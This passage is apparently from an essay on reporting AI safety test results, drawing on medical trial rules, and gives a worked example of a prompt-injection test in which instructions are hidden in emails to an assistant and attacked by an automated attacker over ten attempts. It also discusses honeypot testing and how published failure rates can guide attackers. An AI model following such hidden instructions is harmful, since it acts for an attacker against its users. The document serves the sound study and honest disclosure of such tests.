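Medicine has more developed rules, partly because of earlier failures. Kaur cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as one of the disasters that led to trials with planned sample sizes. McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx, a painkiller whose manufacturer obscured evidence of heart risks for five years before withdrawing the drug.

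Many medical journals expect reports of clinical trials to follow the CONSORT guidelines, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as a precedent for STREAM. Under a 2004 extension on harms, researchers should define the harms they looked for, explain how they collected information about them, and give the number of patients in each analysis. They should report each type of harm separately for each treatment group, along with its severity. The extension also discourages vague statements such as "generally well tolerated", which have much the same weakness as "no evidence of".

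European guidance on product information for medicines covers harmful reactions that doctors report after a drug's release but that never occurred in its trials. The manufacturer can't treat the rate of such a reaction as zero. It uses the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the rate and classifies the reaction by that limit. If none of 3,600 trial patients had the reaction, the limit is 1 in 1,200, and the label lists the reaction as rare, the category for rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

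Developers could adopt these rules with few changes. A grader's instructions would define the harms, and a table could list failures by type and severity instead of only as a total. The treatment groups would be different models, or the same model with and without safeguards. The comparison group would have a different use, because in medicine it shows how often a harm occurs without the drug, while in an AI test a weaker or older model can show whether the test can find the failure, as Sol's high rate did in the honeypot test where Astra scored 0%.

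The comparison with medical trials doesn't hold for attacks because attackers, unlike diseases, can read the report and concentrate on whatever the testers left out. A medical report can describe just the population of patients, but a report on an attack test also has to describe the attacker, including the number of attempts, the tools, and what the attacker knew about the safeguards.

### One result at three lengths

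Suppose a company tests an AI assistant that reads customers' email. It writes 400 scenarios, each with an instruction hidden in a message, and gives an automated attacker ten attempts in each. The standard filters are on, and nobody tests attachments. A language model flags three scenarios as possible failures, but two people read them and agree that the assistant did not follow the hidden instruction. To check the grading, the company puts 100 scenarios with known failures through the same review, which catches 92 of them.

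A headline could read "With filters on, no attack succeeded in 400 e-mail scenarios (ten tries each)." This is longer than "Assistant blocks 100% of attacks", but it gives the number of failures, the number of trials, the unit, the number of tries per scenario and the most important condition.

A single sentence can include the bound and another condition: "With its standard filters on, the assistant followed no hidden instructions in 400 e-mail scenarios with ten attempts each, a result compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% for similar attacks, but the test did not include attachments."

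The full report would have a row like this:

| Failures (x) | Trials (n) | Unit | Attempt budget (b) | 95% upper bound | Grader check | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 confirmed, 3 flagged | 400 planned, 400 graded | One e-mail scenario | 10 | 0.75% with perfect grading, 1.1% allowing for missed failures | Caught 92 of 100 known failures; two people read every flag | Version 2.1, standard filters on, automated attacker, company's own scenarios, no attachments |

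The second bound combines the uncertainty in the test and in the grader check, using the method described earlier. The three flagged scenarios belong in the row because another reviewer might judge them differently. If all three were failures and the grading were otherwise perfect, the upper bound would be 1.9%.

To see which items a short summary can drop, consider what else the shortened result could describe:

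| Item left out | What the result could also describe | Upper bound in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Three scenarios | 63% |
| Unit | 400 attempts in only 20 scenarios | 13.9% of scenarios |
| Attempt budget | One attempt in each scenario | 7.2% for an attacker with ten independent attempts |
| Filters | The assistant without filters | None |
| Grader check | A grader that misses four failures in five | 3.7% |
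| Upper bound | The same test | 0.75%, which a reader can calculate |

The first four items and the number of failures have to stay. The upper bound is helpful but can be cut if space is short, because readers can calculate it from the counts. The grader check can also be cut if the grader is good and the stated bound allows for its errors. If the grader catches only a fifth of failures, even people who read only the headline need to know that.

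The condition that matters most depends on the audience. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's 0.5% browser rate with safeguards applies to its own products, Claude in Chrome and Cowork, and not to the model that other companies build on through the API, which lacks those safeguards. A summary can omit "with filters on" only if every reader will have the filters.

A short summary can omit much of Kaur's template. Few readers will use the likelihood ratio or the correlation between trials, and specialists can look them up in the full report. The full report should include them because nobody can reconstruct a correlation or a detection rate from x and n.

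### Objections to fuller reporting

The most serious objection to the upper bound is that the formula assumes testers drew their trials at random from the attacks or requests they want to describe, which they almost never do. In the e-mail example, the company wrote the scenarios itself, so the 0.75% bound describes an imaginary pool of scenarios that the same people might have written. A reader who forgets the assumption may mistake the bound for a measurement of the assistant's failure rate.

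This is a good reason to state the bound cautiously, for example as "about 1% for similar attacks", but not to leave it out. Without it, readers would see 0%, which relies on the same scenarios and also ignores chance. The bound shows how much uncertainty would remain if the sampling had been perfect. When the testers chose the scenarios for convenience, readers should treat that uncertainty as the minimum. If the testers chose the hardest attacks they could find, the failure rate for ordinary attacks may well be lower than the bound, and the report should explain how they chose them.

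Expert red-teaming doesn't divide naturally into trials, so it is better to report the hours spent, the testers' experience, the access they had and how far they got than to give a percentage.

A more practical complaint is that hardly anyone will read a full report. System cards already run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas, so filling in Kaur's template for each would take 352 entries for a single model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write these reports under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely.

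But a table can be useful even if most people never open it. VentureBeat's reporters found the browser results on page 81 of the Opus 4.8 card and used them to advise buyers. Journalists, auditors and researchers can all do this if the numbers are published. Many of the 352 entries would be identical, since the version, the safeguards and the grader are often the same throughout a test. A developer could state them once and print only the counts and bounds for each policy area. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common template would also save time, because teams would not have to decide each time what to include.

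A full table doesn't guarantee a good summary, as The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 shows. Journalists often work from the developer's summary, so developers can make poor coverage less likely by writing one that gives the count and the main condition in the same sentence.

Finally, details can help attackers. They can reuse an example prompt that succeeded, and a description of the method may be enough for an expert to reproduce the attack. Even failure rates can help. A much higher rate in one policy area shows attackers where to start, and a rate that rises steeply with the number of attempts gives them a reason to keep trying.

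Most of the items in the e-mail row carry little of this risk. The number of trials, the bound and the grader's detection rate don't reveal how to break anything, and attackers can learn how much persistence helps by trying again. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should state what it saw and whether it had enough time to check it.

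Publishing test questions can also spoil a benchmark, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep the questions private and control access to them. The counts from such a benchmark can still be public.
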